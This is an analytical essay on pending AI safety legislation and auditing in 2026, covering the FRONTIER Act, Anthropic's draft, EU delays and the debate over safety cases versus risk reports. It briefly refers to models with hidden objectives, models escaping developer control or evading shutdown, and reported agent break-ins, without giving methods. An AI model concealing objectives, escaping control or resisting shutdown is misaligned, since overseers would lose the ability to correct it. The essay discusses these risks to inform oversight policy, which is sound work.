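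The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, contains two different kinds of check. The first is a yearly audit of whether a large developer has complied with its own published framework. An auditor can do this mostly from records. If the developer has committed to testing for hacking ability before each release, the auditor can look for those tests, but a developer with a weak framework can pass easily.

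The second check applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An "independent verification organization" (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department, must assess whether the developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, precautions meet this standard if they are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

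This definition is very different from the limit of one in ten million per year in the safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues. If an IVO measured all benefits and harms in dollars, a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits could pass with a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, since the expected loss is $10 billion. The IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, which no safety test measures.

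The bill leaves the choice of tests to the IVO. Each applicant for a licence submits the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and a new Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable mitigation. This allows methods to improve without a new law, but it also requires the Under Secretary to find that the tests ensure acceptable mitigation, which no current set of tests can do.

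Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about what auditors can promise. They define four assurance levels:

- The first matches the best of current practice. Auditors can speak mainly about particular systems and depend heavily on what the company gives them. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- The second involves more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at the whole organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
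- The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them in some significant way.

An auditor today could attest that a developer ran the tests it reported, on the version it named, and that the scores match the logs. The auditor could also repeat some of the tests and give an opinion on the methods. The auditor could not honestly guarantee that the developer had concealed nothing, and the science doesn't yet allow anyone to certify that a model has no hidden objective. If a law requires auditors to declare a model simply "safe" or "unsafe", they will have to claim more than they know.

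Another difficulty is that the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer quoted in Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), expects auditors under such a rule to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around, waiting periods for staff who move between companies and their auditors, and a body to audit the auditors.

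The FRONTIER Act relies on licensing instead. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had found the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This rule gives the IVO a good reason to report doubts. But the bill also protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The remaining penalty, losing the licence, would often come only after something had gone wrong.

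A government could do the checking itself. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), commenting on a framework that assumes private assessors, suggests that government assessments might be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier laboratories. It adds that a requirement for assessment is only as effective as the responsible agency's staff and tools allow. That agency, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026).

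### Postponing the duty

The same article describes the EU's decision to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin in August 2026. When negotiators agreed to the delay on 7 May 2026, the technical standards meant to explain the duties were unfinished, so companies would have had to meet a requirement for "appropriate" accuracy with no agreed way of showing that they had. For the sensitive uses listed in the Act, the new date is 16 months after the original one.

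Waiting is reasonable if it leads to the missing standard. A hospital that buys a melanoma detector in 2028 may then be able to compare it with others on the same terms. But if the standard deals mainly with procedure, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect, the hospital would still have to choose its own pass mark. Until the duties begin, people are also exposed to systems that nobody was required to check under these rules.

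The delay also gave opponents of the rules a chance to weaken them. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, supported by France and Italy, lobbied to exempt regulated products from the Act entirely, and the deal nearly collapsed.

The EU kept its duties for general-purpose models in force even though the evidence is weakest there. Loss of control is much harder to measure than the accuracy of a mole detector. Keeping these duties in force makes sense if the size of the possible harm matters more than how well anyone can measure it. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin thinks that rules to slow automated AI research must be in place within nine months, because AI research could begin to run by itself in the summer of 2027. On that forecast, a 16-month delay would put those rules in place too late.

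### What would block or clear a model under the pending bills

In June 2026, without any rule about evidence, the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls.

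The FRONTIER Act would replace such improvisation with a procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a model helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), no other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds.

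The procedure is detailed, but the evidence it requires is not:

- The Secretary can issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary determination and without any technical assessment.
- A final order lasts 90 days and needs the full written finding. The Secretary must include a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods that bear on the question.
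- If the developer asks for a hearing on the provisional order, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill's list of definitions does not include this phrase.
- The order must state the conditions for lifting it.

The Secretary has an incentive not to publish good methods, because the department must apply them before each finding if it does and can make findings without them if it doesn't. Congress could remove this incentive by requiring the department to publish methods by a fixed date.

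The conditions for lifting an order are the closest the bill comes to a pass mark. They can be specific, since an official writes them for one model and one danger. For instance, an order might last until an outside team tries to reproduce a particular jailbreak and fails. But the developer would learn the standard only after the government had stopped the model.

The deadlines also limit the evidence anyone could gather. The laboratory work in the biology trial alone took more than eight weeks, longer than a provisional order lasts. In practice, the Secretary would have to rely on existing results, quick tests or the IVO, which must report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of identifying it.

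Anthropic's draft sets a similar threshold of harm but makes it harder for the government to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Hashim adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause. The draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. It also never lets the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe.

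How much a court defers to the regulator could decide a case. Suppose two outside evaluators disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, much as they did about GPT-6.2 Astra's biology skills. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so a Secretary who explained why the more worried evaluator was more convincing would probably win. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have to decide which evaluator was right.

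Anthropic's head of federal affairs said after the leak that the company would revise the draft's wording on state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that goes much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its proposals, which include safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models, evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access", and government authority to block models deemed unsafe. They also include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. That would be long enough for the laboratory work of another biology trial, if someone had recruited the participants beforehand.

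The table shows what happens under each proposal when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

| Proposal | What the government needs before it can stop a model | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary one is enough for 45 days | The model stays available after any provisional order ends |
| Anthropic's October draft | A judge's agreement that there is a foreseeable, near-term risk from one of three causes | The model stays available |
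| AI Kill Switch Act | A reported incident outside structured testing | The model stays available |
| SAFE AI Act, in outline | A "serious and immediate danger", for its emergency power | The emergency power doesn't apply |
| MONITOR Act | Nothing, because the developer needs approval before release | The developer presumably has to wait |
| Amodei's November outline | A judgement that the model is unsafe, or a missed threshold | Depends on how the thresholds are worded |
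| Australia's plan | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would apparently not cover the event that prompted it. Excluding tests would also prevent the department from using the bill to act on some of the earliest evidence that a model is dangerous.

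The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are still taking advice on its wording. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). That seems to put the burden on the developer, whereas an emergency power puts it on the government. The final text could combine the two approaches by requiring a justification before release and keeping the emergency power for cases where the justification fails.

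Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that it would require government approval before an advanced model's release. This would reverse the burden of proof more completely than Anthropic did for biology, because Anthropic added protections and still released its model. A regulator with this power would need a standard for approval, or the length of delays would depend on how cautious officials felt.

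Australia announced its plan on 10 November, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website. The plan would create a regulator and give frontier companies six duties, including independent evaluation and the management of "serious risks". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has not yet said what counts as a serious risk, what an independent evaluation must include or which companies would be covered. The government could still avoid a gap in the American bills by specifying, before it writes the penalties, which results would count against a model.

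Several groups object to letting developers set their own standards. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports and FAR.AI asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Under a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the standards, and auditors would verify that developers meet them before release (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). This would prevent a developer from passing an audit against a weak framework of its own, but government experts would still have to choose thresholds from the same uncertain results.

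### Whether to ask for a safety case

Some researchers want regulators to require only what someone can verify. For hidden objectives, Seth and Sankarapu would rather narrow the claim than accept weak proof. Verifiable requirements can still go beyond paperwork. Wiblin reports that California's governor has recommended letting the state cap how much computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI. Inspectors could measure computing power without knowing whether a model is aligned, although they would need a way to tell research from other work. They could also partly test a rule that a company must be able to shut its models down, by ordering a drill and timing it. The drill wouldn't show whether the company could shut down a model that was trying to avoid it.

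The weakness of this position is that the most serious risks are among the hardest to verify. A regulator that asked only for registries, drills and computing records could enforce every rule and still not know whether a model might help someone make a weapon.

Buhl and colleagues would instead have regulators require an outcome and let developers decide how to prove they have achieved it. Developers know their own systems best, and they could use new methods without waiting for officials to rewrite a rule. But this works only if developers can produce adequate proof and reviewers can recognise it. In their article for AISI, written before February 2025, Buhl and colleagues said that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases", because nobody knew how to argue robustly that a frontier system is safe. They thought safety cases would probably be most useful for now in companies' internal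 decisions.

Later work has defined the problems more precisely but has not solved them. DeepMind's safety case and RobotCorp's both still lacked evidence for important claims. A regulator that demanded a complete safety case now would have to refuse every leading model or accept cases it knew were incomplete.

An older objection is that writing a safety case encourages people to look for evidence that they are right. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, because people who set out to prove safety tend to overlook contrary evidence. The Nimrod aircraft fire that Haddon-Cave investigated supports this. The people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had largely assumed that it was already safe because it had flown for 30 years.

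Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, has the same worry about AI researchers. He also thinks that if very powerful AI arrives soon, companies are unlikely to produce convincing safety cases, and unlikely to slow down when they fail to. He would rather have them publish risk reports, which set out the evidence of danger whether or not it supports release. Joshua Clymer, who led the work on the safeguards safety case, is more positive about safety cases. Clymer expects them to help mostly by making researchers think more clearly, because they have to consider failures too rare to appear in tests. But Clymer also prefers risk reports for now, because a full safety case takes more work and would restrict development more.

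A risk report avoids pressure to reach a favourable conclusion, but it doesn't determine whether the model can be released. If a company reports a 3% chance of a catastrophe and no rule specifies what happens next, it can publish the number and release the model. A safety case at least requires the company to argue that a 3% chance is acceptable, which would be difficult.

A regulator can also use each document to correct the other. It could require the developer to report all the evidence of danger first and have a separate team, paid to find faults, add its own defeaters before anyone writes the argument for release. This would reduce the bias that Leveson describes but would take more staff and time.

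Greenblatt raises another problem that neither document solves. Some researchers build tests that could support a safety case if the result were good but wouldn't change anyone's plans if it were bad. A regulator can check for this by asking the developer, before the test begins, to write down which result would stop the release. If the developer can't name one, the test can't count as evidence that the release is safe.
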